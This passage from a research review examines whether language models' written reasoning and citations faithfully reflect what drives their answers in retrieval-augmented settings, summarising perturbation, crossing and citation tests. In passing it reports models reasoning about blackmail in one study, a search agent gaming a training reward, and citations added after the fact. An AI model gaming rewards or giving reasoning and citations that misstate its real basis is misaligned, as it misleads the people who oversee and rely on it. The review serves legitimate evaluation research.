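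The effect of replacing a sentence also depends on who wrote the replacement. In *Thought Branches* (2025), models reasoned about whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacements had almost no effect on the decision. Replacements the models wrote themselves had much larger effects, and for some sentences the blackmail or reporting disappeared. The handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. A small effect from an edit that doesn't fit the text is therefore weak evidence that the original sentence was unimportant.

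When the model writes the replacement, it may produce nearly the same sentence again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore calculates a separate score using only replacements with a different meaning. The two scores can rank the same sentence quite differently.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared whole tests against a known answer. They gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same response. For example, one copy's false fact is that Rihanna is a researcher and the other's is that she is a lawyer, so both answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should score the explanation that matches a copy's false fact higher than the other explanation, which guessing would do half the time.

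| Test, fact-checking task | Qwen 2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Filler text | 82.4% | 28.0% |
| Inserted mistake | 49.3% | 40.5% |
| Paraphrase | 56.1% | 56.3% |

Filler text was the best of these four tests on one model and the worst on the other. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, significantly beating chance in five of eight combinations of task and model. Some failures may have occurred because the models didn't adopt the false facts, especially in a task on analogies. The tests in the table measure changes in probability. Versions that only record whether the answer changed scored far below 50%, partly because they often give both explanations the same score, which Zaman and Srivastava count as a failure.

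A model can still recall the information in a deleted sentence, so another approach is to remove that knowledge from its parameters. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), this may not solve the problem, because making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score substantially.

### Do the scores only track accuracy?

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examines a score that Lanham and colleagues used as a simpler substitute for truncation and mistake tests when comparing models of different sizes. The score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. A high share supposedly shows that the reasoning is unfaithful, because the model did not need it.

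But accurate models have to agree with themselves. If a model is 90% accurate with reasoning and 85% accurate without it, at least 75% of its answers must be the same, since both are correct. Weak models can also score high, by picking the same letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues correct for this as follows:

normalised score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged when the options are shuffled

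Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the score across models and tasks before this correction, and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the score is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because being right more often does not by itself make a model's reasoning unfaithful.

The conclusion is sound, but the 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction itself depends on accuracy. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that is always right scores 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, because it gives the same letter only a quarter of the time when the options are reordered. The correction would therefore produce some correlation with accuracy regardless of how the written reasoning affected the answers.

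Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, looked for the same problem in individual answers. They tested a score that removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, using a benchmark of chains that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. They measured the chance that a test ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Assuming that wrong answers have unfaithful chains gave 0.696. The step-removal score gave 0.349, so it usually ranked the pair the wrong way round.

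Accuracy does not fully explain this failure. The score did even worse among correct answers (0.333), and was close to guessing among wrong ones (0.470). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer even when a step is missing, so its reasoning looks unnecessary. Copying could also contribute, because after an early step is removed, the model can still copy any answer stated later in the chain.

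These results come from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only 74 of the correct answers had unfaithful chains. The annotators could probably also see whether an answer was right, which may have influenced their labels. Still, the results suggest that a low flip rate is not evidence of unfaithful reasoning, even when the test is restricted to the baseline-correct set to remove differences in correctness.

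## What do tests show that change both documents and reasoning?

A retrieved document can affect an answer in two ways. The model may copy a fact from the document into its reasoning and derive the answer from that reasoning, or it may take the fact directly from the document as it writes the answer, whatever its reasoning contains. Changing only the document mixes the two effects, because the model then writes new reasoning as well. To separate them, a researcher has to change the document and the reasoning independently.

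### Crossing documents with reasoning

For the bridge at Halvery, the researcher takes both versions of the town history (1911 and 1921) and the chain of thought the model writes from each. One chain ends in 42 and the other in 32. Pairing each chain with each version gives four combinations. Suppose the researcher tests all four on 100 similar questions, has the model answer immediately after the supplied reasoning, and counts planted answers such as 32.

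| Planted answers out of 100 | Reasoning from the original page | Reasoning from the altered page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original page in the prompt | 2 | 62 |
| Altered page in the prompt | 12 | 90 |

An ordinary document test compares only 2 with 90, since the page and the reasoning change together. The other two combinations separate the paths:

| Effect | What changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
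| Total | Page and reasoning | 90 − 2 = 88 |
| Direct | Page only | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Through the reasoning | Reasoning only | 62 − 2 = 60 |

Statisticians call the last two the *natural direct effect* and the *natural indirect effect*. Here they add up to 70, not 88, because on some questions the model gives the planted answer only when the page and the reasoning both support it. Changing the reasoning therefore adds 78 planted answers when the altered page is in the prompt, compared with 60 when the original page is.

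The direct effect includes any calculation that the model does without writing it down. The effect through the reasoning includes copying if the chain states its answer, which is the problem Garcia found with answer lines.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* estimates how much a hint pointing to one option of a multiple-choice question affects the answer directly, and how much it affects the answer through the reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger for hints placed in metadata, while the effect through the reasoning was generally larger for hints made with black squares. The test used hints rather than retrieved documents. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes a related test that keeps the evidence fixed, edits the reasoning and measures whether the evidence still supports the answer.

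### The full crossing on real questions

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested all four combinations of original or altered passages with reasoning based on original or altered passages. They used questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that require two facts. A language model proposed a false answer of the right type, and a program replaced the true answer with it throughout the supporting passages. The researchers kept a question only if a model could find the intended answer in each version of the passages, which left 683 HotpotQA and 417 MuSiQue questions. Each tested model then wrote a chain of reasoning from each version. If either chain didn't state the answer given in its version, the researchers dropped the question for that model.

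The tests obtained the final answers in two ways, neither of which let the model reason any further. In *continuation*, the stored reasoning sits in the model's own thinking block, after the passages. In a *separate call*, a new request gives the model the question, the reasoning and then the passages, all as text from the user.

The table shows what gpt-oss-20b did on HotpotQA when the passages and the reasoning disagreed.

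| In the prompt | Continuation: followed passages | Continuation: followed reasoning | Separate call: followed passages | Separate call: followed reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original passages, reasoning from altered ones | 31.7% | 61.7% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| Altered passages, reasoning from original ones | 16.3% | 77.1% | 71.7% | 22.5% |

The share of planted answers gives an estimate of how much each change affects the model's answers. In continuation, changing only the reasoning produced the planted answer 61.7% of the time, and changing only the passages produced it 16.3% of the time. In a separate call, the figures were 9.4% for reasoning and 71.7% for passages. These figures slightly overstate the effects, because up to 8% of answers could have been the planted one with nothing altered. Given the same texts, the same model therefore relied mostly on its reasoning in continuation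 and mostly on the passages in a separate call.

The model followed the reasoning more often when it supported the original answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized that answer during training, or that the altered passages may still have contained clues to it.

They also measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the reasoning and the passages stayed the same:

| Model and dataset | Followed passages: continuation | Followed passages: separate call | Loss without reasoning: continuation | Loss without reasoning: separate call |
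| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

A researcher who only deleted the reasoning would conclude that the two set-ups use it about equally, because the losses differ by at most 4.7 points. However, the rates of following the passages differ by 30 to 61 points.

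The same problem with removing documents appears in a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In separate calls on HotpotQA, removing all the documents changed only 6.9% of its answers, while removing the reasoning changed 23.9%. Yet when the documents and reasoning conflicted, the model followed the documents 58.4% of the time. Removing the documents probably had little effect because the reasoning already contained what the model needed from them.

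Much of the difference between the set-ups comes from the order of the texts. When Li and colleagues put the passages before the reasoning in the separate call, the share of HotpotQA answers that followed the passages fell by 36 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31 points for Qwen3-14B. It fell by only 7 points for gpt-oss-20b, so most of that model's gap between the set-ups must come from the position of the reasoning in the thinking block and the different instructions.

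### What the reasoning carries

In these tests, the reasoning affected answers largely through its conclusion. For two Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the last line of the chain left accuracy within 2 points of the full chain's, while removing that line lowered it by 2.9 to 8.5 points. When they replaced the right answer in a chain with the title of an irrelevant passage and left the documents unchanged, four Qwen3 models answered incorrectly between 39.9% and 63.6% of the questions they had first got right. The selection of questions adds to this effect, since they kept only chains that stated an answer.

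Removing irrelevant passages helped most when it happened before the model wrote its reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% on MuSiQue with irrelevant passages mixed in throughout. Removing them only for the final answer raised the score to 39.5%, and removing them before the reasoning as well raised it to 47.0%.

Li and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA questions that it had failed with only irrelevant passages, both in a separate call and in continuation. New reasoning written from the right passages corrected about half of these failures in both set-ups. Changing only the passages and keeping the old reasoning corrected 32.4% in a separate call and 4.1% in continuation.

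Telling Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning and follow the passages in any disagreement did not help. It followed the old reasoning 73.6% of the time with the instruction and 72.2% without it. The model wrote almost no extra text, so it had little room to check. When it could reason afresh, with the old reasoning presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passages 86.6% of the time. The low rates of following the passages in continuation therefore apply to a model that must answer at once, and they would probably be much higher if the model could keep reasoning.

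### Reasoning without the text that misled it

A smaller version of the crossing uses only reasoning that the model wrote after seeing misleading text, and places it in a prompt without that text. Any remaining shift towards the planted answer must then come through the reasoning. *Thought Branches* introduced this method, called *transplant resampling*, for exam questions with hints such as a professor's opinion.

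Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a one-sentence hint to each medical question, either fabricated evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. Such a hint resembles an altered document more than most hints do, though nothing was retrieved. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong option 63% of the time after the fabricated evidence and 73% after the assertion.

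They then selected 40 chains, 20 for each kind of sentence, in which this model reached the planted answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each chain at every fourth sentence, moved the part before the cut to the original question and had the model finish it 30 times. The planted answer typically reached a probability of 50% about 35% of the way through chains written under fabricated evidence and 72% of the way through chains written under an assertion.

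Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an assertion affects it closer to the conclusion. This is plausible, but they did not transplant chains written without any misleading text. A model may commit to an answer late in ordinary reasoning too, which would explain some of the later rise. The results also cover only chains that led to the planted answer, on questions where the added sentence raised that answer's probability by more than 20 points. They show that a text can influence an answer through written reasoning that never mentions it, but not how often this happens.

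### Context-Driven Decomposition

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen and colleagues have the model write out how it deals with a conflict, then corrupt what it wrote. Their prompt, *Context-Driven Decomposition* (CDD), asks for five steps:

1. State the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, pick out the premises responsible and judge whether they contradict established facts.
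5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

Given the altered page on Halvery, the model might write 32 in step 1 and 42 in step 2, identify the opening year in step 4, and choose between the two answers in step 5. The model has already seen the page by step 2, so its answer there is not a closed-book answer.

Chen and colleagues took 2,250 questions and claims in equal parts from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER, a dataset for checking facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash altered the context of each one by swapping a name, shifting a date, adding a contradiction or adding distracting evidence. In a manual check of 200 altered records, 92% contained a genuine conflict. The same model then answered:

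| Gemini-2.5-Flash, accuracy | 2,250 altered records | 2,250 original records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 44.7% | – |
| Ordinary RAG prompt | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Prompt that warns of conflicts | 73.5% | – |
| CDD | 78.1% | 67.2% |

CDD raised accuracy by 15.1 points on the altered records and lowered it by 17.7 points on the original ones. At these rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than 54% of contexts were altered. The prompt that warns of conflicts achieved about 70% of CDD's gain on the altered records, even though the model was instructed not to write any reasoning, so most of the improvement doesn't require the five steps.

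Surprisingly, CDD was more accurate with altered contexts than with the originals. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered contexts still contained evidence for the right answer. The 78.1% figure would be too high if, as they also suggest, the text matching counted partial or hedged answers as correct.

To test whether the answer depended on the five steps, researchers inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning and made it give a final answer. They measured *Causal Sensitivity*, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy with intact reasoning.

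All the records in this test have altered contexts, so only the reasoning changes. CDD's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a sensitivity of (78.1 − 28.0) ÷ 78.1 = 64.1%. At least that share of the originally correct answers became wrong, since wrong answers that become correct can offset some of the losses.

The main confound is that the inserted sentence both falsely claims that no conflict exists and commits the model to trusting a context that the researchers know is misleading. A model that follows this commitment will give wrong answers whether or not it had been using the five steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose changing only a fact in step 2. For Halvery, this would mean changing the remembered answer to 32 without adding advice about what to trust.

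The drop to 28.0% is also larger than expected if the sentence only cancelled the check for conflicts, which should have returned accuracy to roughly the 63.0% of the ordinary RAG prompt. The interruption may have caused the further fall by disrupting the required output format. Chen and colleagues suspect such a problem in another test, where they cut the reasoning after step 2 and accuracy fell to 32.6%, well below the 44.7% that the model scored with no context.

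Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning was much less sensitive to the same sentence. Its accuracy on the altered records fell from 63.7% to 61.1%, a sensitivity of 4.1%, so the sentence does not mislead Gemini in every setting. But even without the sentence, ordinary reasoning had barely improved on the RAG prompt, so it had little resistance to misleading contexts that the sentence could weaken.

CDD also raised the accuracy of three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) on the altered records by 2.2 to 4.6 points. Yet corrupting the steps barely changed their accuracy, with sensitivities between −3% and +7%. Either the models did not need the five steps to reach their answers, or they detected the error in the inserted sentence and disregarded it. Causal Sensitivity is near zero in both cases, so it cannot show whether the steps caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues ran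 each test once and reported no paired significance tests, so such small differences are somewhat uncertain.

### Does the reasoning change when the answer does?

Another approach is to compare a model's reasoning before and after its answer changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, did this with questions from PopQA, a dataset of simple facts. The study tested eight models, two of which were others in the set with thinking mode switched on. The comparison used facts about obscure subjects, each paired with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer.

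Both versions of the prompt contained the same document and differed only in framing. In one version, the model answered the question, and the user then reported finding a source that disagreed. In the other, the model was told to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. When a model followed the document in one version and gave the right answer in the other, the two responses formed a *flip pair*. The study therefore tests how reasoning changes when the instructions, rather than a document, change the answer.

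There were 71 flip pairs. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and had a program score how similar the remaining texts were in meaning:

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Same question, opposite answers (flip pairs) | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Different questions, same model | 0.140 |

The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind identical ones. In one pair of opposite answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician, as the document claimed. Both times, it recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, but it rejected the document's claim only once.

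Jeripity Venkata concludes that the reasoning is mostly a display of knowledge and that people monitoring a model should look at its stated confidence instead. The similarity scores are weak evidence for this. Two reasoning chains about the bridge at Halvery would score as nearly identical if one used 1911 and the other 1921, even though that one digit would fully explain their different answers. Removing phrases that credit the document also deletes some of the text most likely to explain the model's choice. The reasoning also rarely contradicted the answer. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, a search confirmed only one whose reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong.

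GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer flipped (by 0.132, with a 95% interval from 0.077 to 0.188). Its reasoning included specific facts in one version and expressions of uncertainty in the other. Each model had only 3 to 13 flip pairs, so the lack of a clear difference in the other models is weak evidence that there is none.

For models with a separate thinking text, the hidden thinking differed more within flip pairs than the explanation shown to the user did (similarity 0.709 vs. 0.787, p = 0.033). Most of this difference came from 13 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test that uses only the visible explanation may therefore miss changes in the hidden thinking.

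### Counting mentions and flips together

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions, for example by turning "acute" into "chronic", negating a symptom or changing the patient's age. After each edit, they recorded whether the answer changed and whether the new chain of thought mentioned the edited detail, which is a more specific check than similarity. The test involves no retrieved documents, so it is not a RAG test. The table covers 10,615 edits across 11 open models.

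| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the *Chain-Decoupling Rate* and treat it as a sign that the reasoning does not track the evidence. In some cases the reasoning clearly did not. For example, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about acute mountain sickness when it was asked about preventing the chronic form, even though the edited question no longer mentioned the acute form.

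But an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. For 98.5% of the 197 edited questions they reviewed, two clinicians agreed that the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. If a patient's age makes no difference to the right treatment, a good chain of thought may leave it out. The 72.9% therefore includes both chains that overlooked an important detail and chains that left out an unimportant one.

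The 16.6% is more interesting for tracing influence, because the answer changed although the chain never mentioned the edit. Some of these edits may have affected the answer directly, or changed the reasoning without appearing in it. Others may have flipped the answer only because the wording changed. Wording changes alone probably explain a good share of these flips, because across all the edits to questions and chains, no model's flip rate was more than about 8 percentage points higher after meaningful edits than after harmless ones.

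The word-matching rule that detected mentions was also unreliable, since about half the mentions it found were false. This error hardly affects the main figure, because the Chain-Decoupling Rate was 74.3% when a language model judged the chains by meaning instead. It matters more for the 2.9% of cases with both a mention and a flip, some of which are probably coincidences.

Xu and colleagues also corrupted the chains of thought and found a median change in accuracy of about zero across 14 models. This is weak evidence that the models ignored their reasoning, because the models could solve the intact question again, and because answers that became correct can offset answers that became wrong. Nine of the models did about as well without any reasoning (a median difference of 0.4 points), which suggests that many of the questions didn't require it.

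### Systems that search several times

When a system searches repeatedly, a false passage can also affect the answer by changing what the system searches for next. Suppose an agent looks up who designed the bridge at Halvery and then searches for that person's birthplace. If the first passage names the wrong designer, the second search will retrieve documents about the wrong person. CUE-R keeps the other passages fixed when it changes one, so it doesn't measure this effect.

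Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, let the agent carry on after the change. They altered one fact in the passages from its first, second or third search, then had the agent continue from there with new searches, new reasoning and a new answer. The agents were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A program sorted the final answers into three groups:

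- **Resisted:** the answer is correct, even if it also mentions the false value.
- **Absorbed:** the answer is wrong and contains words from the false value.
- **Derailed:** the answer is wrong in some other way.

| Altered search | Cases | Resisted | Absorbed | Derailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 311 | 220 (71%) | 32 (10%) | 59 (19%) |
| Second | 168 | 117 (70%) | 20 (12%) | 31 (18%) |
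| Third | 48 | 13 (27%) | 8 (17%) | 27 (56%) |

Pothuru and colleagues call the resisted share *recovery*, which was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.27. It is different from the repair rate. Recovery may be high after an early change because the agent can search again. The researchers altered only the agent's copy of a passage, so later searches could retrieve the correct version. If the false fact had been in the searchable collection, recovery would probably have been lower.

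Chance alone cannot explain the drop at the third search, where the 48 cases give a 95% interval of about 17% to 41%. But the drop may partly reflect harder questions, because all 48 cases come from MuSiQue, whereas the first two rows also include the easier HotpotQA. Greater depth does not always reduce recovery. In a separate test on MuSiQue with cruder faults, such as missing or irrelevant passages, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 82%, 84% and 82% of the time at the three depths.

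The experiment by Pothuru and colleagues also lacks a control in which the agent continues from an unaltered passage. The agents sampled their text at the providers' default temperatures, so some would have failed anyway, and those failures would be counted as derailed. Poor substitutions may have caused other failures. In one case, a program replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in a question about a country's president, and the agent replied that the president's name was not provided. This counts as derailed, but it is weak evidence of how agents handle plausible errors.

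The agents repeated false values mainly when the altered fact was the answer itself. They repeated the false value for 15% of these changes, 7% of changes to a linking fact that a later search needed, and none of the 74 changes to other details. The false value appeared in a later search query in 19 of 301 cases. An altered passage can redirect a search without its exact words appearing in the query, so 19 is the minimum number of cases in which a change affected a later search.

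Pothuru and colleagues also tested two methods for finding which search they had altered. Both repaired one search at a time until the answer became correct, but one kept all the later passages fixed, while the other let the agent search again after the repair. When the second search had been altered, keeping the passages fixed identified it in 59% of failures, and searching again did so in only 14%. The repeated searches probably caused the lower score. That method repaired the first search first, and rerunning everything after it also replaced the altered passage from the second search with a clean copy. The answer then became correct, so the method identified the wrong search.

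### Scoring each step separately

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, evaluate the same kind of system without changing anything. They give separate scores to three links in the process:

- **Think–Search:** whether the reasoning justifies the next search query.
- **Information–Think:** whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text.
- **Think–Answer:** whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

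A language model judged the first two links in the table below, and a text match checked whether the answer appeared in the reasoning. The agents all have 7 billion parameters and were trained by reinforcement learning to search.

| Agent, HotpotQA | Correct answers | Think–Search | Information–Think | Think–Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
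| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

Accuracy varies by only 3 points, while the other scores vary by 43 to 79 points. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward shows this gap most clearly. It answered 43.6% of questions correctly, but the answer appeared in its last piece of reasoning only 12.2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that it often wrote only that it needed more information, searched until it reached the limit and then had to answer. Most of its correct answers must therefore have come from the retrieved text, earlier reasoning or memory.

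The scores depend on the measurement method. For the standard Search-R1, the Think–Answer score was 77.4% by text matching and 46.1% when a model trained to detect logical support judged the answers. Zhou and colleagues prefer text matching here because the judging model often rejected short answers that the reasoning did support.

Even an accurate score would measure only how consistent the texts are with each other. Reasoning that correctly summarises a passage scores perfectly on Information–Think, even if the model would have given the same answer without the passage. An agent that accepts a false claim from a passage can also score perfectly on all three links, because its reasoning uses the passage and its answer follows from the reasoning.

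Zhou and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with a reward for using retrieved text. Across seven datasets, the average Information–Think score rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the score reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They attribute this to the agent learning to satisfy the reward in ways that made it worse at finding answers.

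## What can a changed or unchanged answer show about reliance on context?

Suppose a model has a page of town history in its prompt, answers that the bridge at Halvery was 42 years old, and cites the page. "The model relied on the page" could mean four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Why the easy inference fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page was necessary for the answer | Remove it and ask again | The model may know the year but decline to answer once the page is gone |
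| The page was sufficient for the answer | Find a prompt without the page on which the model fails, then add the page | A right answer with the page proves little if the model is also right without it |
| The model used the page | Delete or change the year on it, or trace the year inside the model | The model may read the year on the page but fall back on memory after the edit |
| The citation reports that use correctly | Compare the citation with the results of the other tests | The model may answer from memory, then cite the page because it agrees |

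### Necessity and sufficiency

*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) applies the standard definitions of *necessity* and *sufficiency* from the theory of causation to the choice of worked examples for prompts. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome disappears when its cause is removed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause produces the outcome. A researcher can run a language model on a prompt both with and without an example, whereas nobody can observe a patient both with and without a treatment at the same time.

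Let *R* be the number of questions that a model gets right with a document and wrong without it. Then

necessity = *R* ÷ questions right with the document

sufficiency = *R* ÷ questions wrong without the document

Necessity is the conditional flip rate for removing the document, or the share of correct answers that become wrong without it. Sufficiency is the repair rate for adding the document, or the share of wrong answers that become correct with it. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, classed questions as easy if the model answered them correctly without documents and hard if it did not. With one relevant document, Gemma3-27B answered 90.4% of the easy TriviaQA questions and 65.2% of the hard ones correctly. Sufficiency is therefore 65.2%, but necessity depends on the mix of questions. It would be 42% if half the questions were easy and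 15% if 80% were. A low necessity rate may therefore only mean that the model already knew most of the answers.

Both measures also depend on what else is in the prompt, so researchers sometimes remove documents jointly. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, compares the answer from each input alone with the answer from both together. Under its rule, an input is decisive if it is the only one that reproduces the joint answer. If each input reproduces that answer alone, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. For Halvery, neither the town history nor the newspaper article would give 42 alone, so the model would count as needing both. When either input is enough, however, the comparison doesn't show which one the model used.

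### When the answer stays the same

If the researcher deletes the page and the model still answers 42, it may never have used the page. It may also have read 1911 on the page the first time, then recalled it from training or found it in another document the second time. The unchanged answer doesn't show which of these happened. The same ambiguity applies to the Claude models whose accuracy barely changed when Chen and colleagues corrupted their written reasoning steps.

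A document can also influence the model without changing its answer. Yeh and Li found that the model's responses to easy questions had a significantly higher log-likelihood with a relevant document than without one. The document made the model more confident in answers it could already give.

Whether a model answers from memory instead of the context depends partly on its training. Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. They gave both versions either a relevant document or one retrieved for an unrelated question.

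| Gemma3-27B, easy TriviaQA questions | Right with relevant document | Right with random document | Declined with random document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before instruction tuning | 92.4% | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| After instruction tuning | 90.4% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

Replacing the relevant document with a random one lowers accuracy by 3% of its original value in the untuned model and by 98% in the tuned one. The tuned model had answered all of these questions correctly with no document, so the 98% drop doesn't show that it needed the document. The test mostly measured whether it would still answer when the document was useless. Accuracy fell less in other tuned models. With a random document, Llama4-17B still answered 38.8% of its easy TriviaQA questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 33.9%.

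### When the answer changes

Changing 1911 to 1921 removes a true year and adds a false one. If the answer changes from 42 to 32, the false year very probably influenced the second answer, leaving aside chance changes. This doesn't show that the true year influenced the first answer, because the model may have given that answer from memory, which the false year then overrode.

A changed answer doesn't show that the model's first answer relied on a document. This is clearest when the first prompt contained no documents. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked models whether political claims were true or false. GPT-4o was right 67.3% of the time with no documents and 46.0% with misleading Reddit posts. The posts changed many answers that could not have depended on any document.

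A replacement can even bring in an answer that it doesn't support. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, asked ATLAS, an early RAG model, for the capital of Sweden and varied the sentence in its context:

| What the sentence in the context stated | Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm was made Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
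| Milan was made Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan has been famous in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been famous since 1634 (no mention of Sweden) | Stockholm | 0.67 |

The third sentence does not call Milan a capital, yet ATLAS's confidence in Milan was higher than after the explicit false claim. Farahani and Johansson conclude that the model relies more on context than on memory when it can use either. The table supports this for contexts that contain a new name. It is weaker evidence for the original context, because they kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without context.

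Adding a third condition, in which the researcher deletes the year without replacing it, helps separate these possibilities:

| Answer with the year deleted | Answer with the year changed to 1921 | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Not enough information" | 32 | The model took the year from the page both times |
| 42 | 32 | The model had another source for 1911, and the false year overrode it |
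| 42 | 42 | The model had another source and kept to it |
| "Not enough information" | 42 | The model knew the year but would not supply it when the page left it out |

Even with all three conditions, the middle two rows don't show whether the model used the true year on the original page. The first row is good evidence that it did, but a model that could give the year without the page, and followed the page when the two conflicted, would behave the same way.

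### Counting only answers the model already knew

If a study counts only questions that the model answers correctly closed-book, the model did not need retrieval for any of them. The flip rate then measures how often bad context changes answers the model already knew. Like the context bias in ClashEval, it needs a second rate for questions whose answers the model did not know, because a model could get a perfect 0% by ignoring every document.

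A study restricted to known answers leaves out the hard questions for which people build RAG systems, and models do worse on these even when given a relevant document. Across the three tuned models and four datasets in Yeh and Li's study, models given a relevant document correctly answered 73% to 95% of easy questions and 35% to 81% of hard ones. Some of the failures on hard questions may be due to missing information, since Yeh and Li counted a document as relevant even if it contained only part of the supporting information.

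Some of the "known" answers may also be lucky guesses, especially when a question has only two possible answers. In Zeng and colleagues' study, Llama 3 got 62.5% of the political claims right without documents. The guessing formula used earlier implies that 60% of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

### Citations added after the fact

A citation is the model's report of where a statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model may know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as if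 the model had used the document.

They reason that if the model's answer stays the same, adding irrelevant text should not affect its citations. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG:

1. The model answers a question from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages, and cites its sources.
2. The researchers take a short statement that the model cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
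3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, later repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets, appending four consecutive words from the model's answer. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

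| Document that received the planted words | Command R+ cited it | Qwen2.5-7B cited it because of the plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an unrelated question | 12% | 2–11% |
| Relevant but uncited | 57% | 3–15% |
| Cited for a different statement | 55% | 11–20% |

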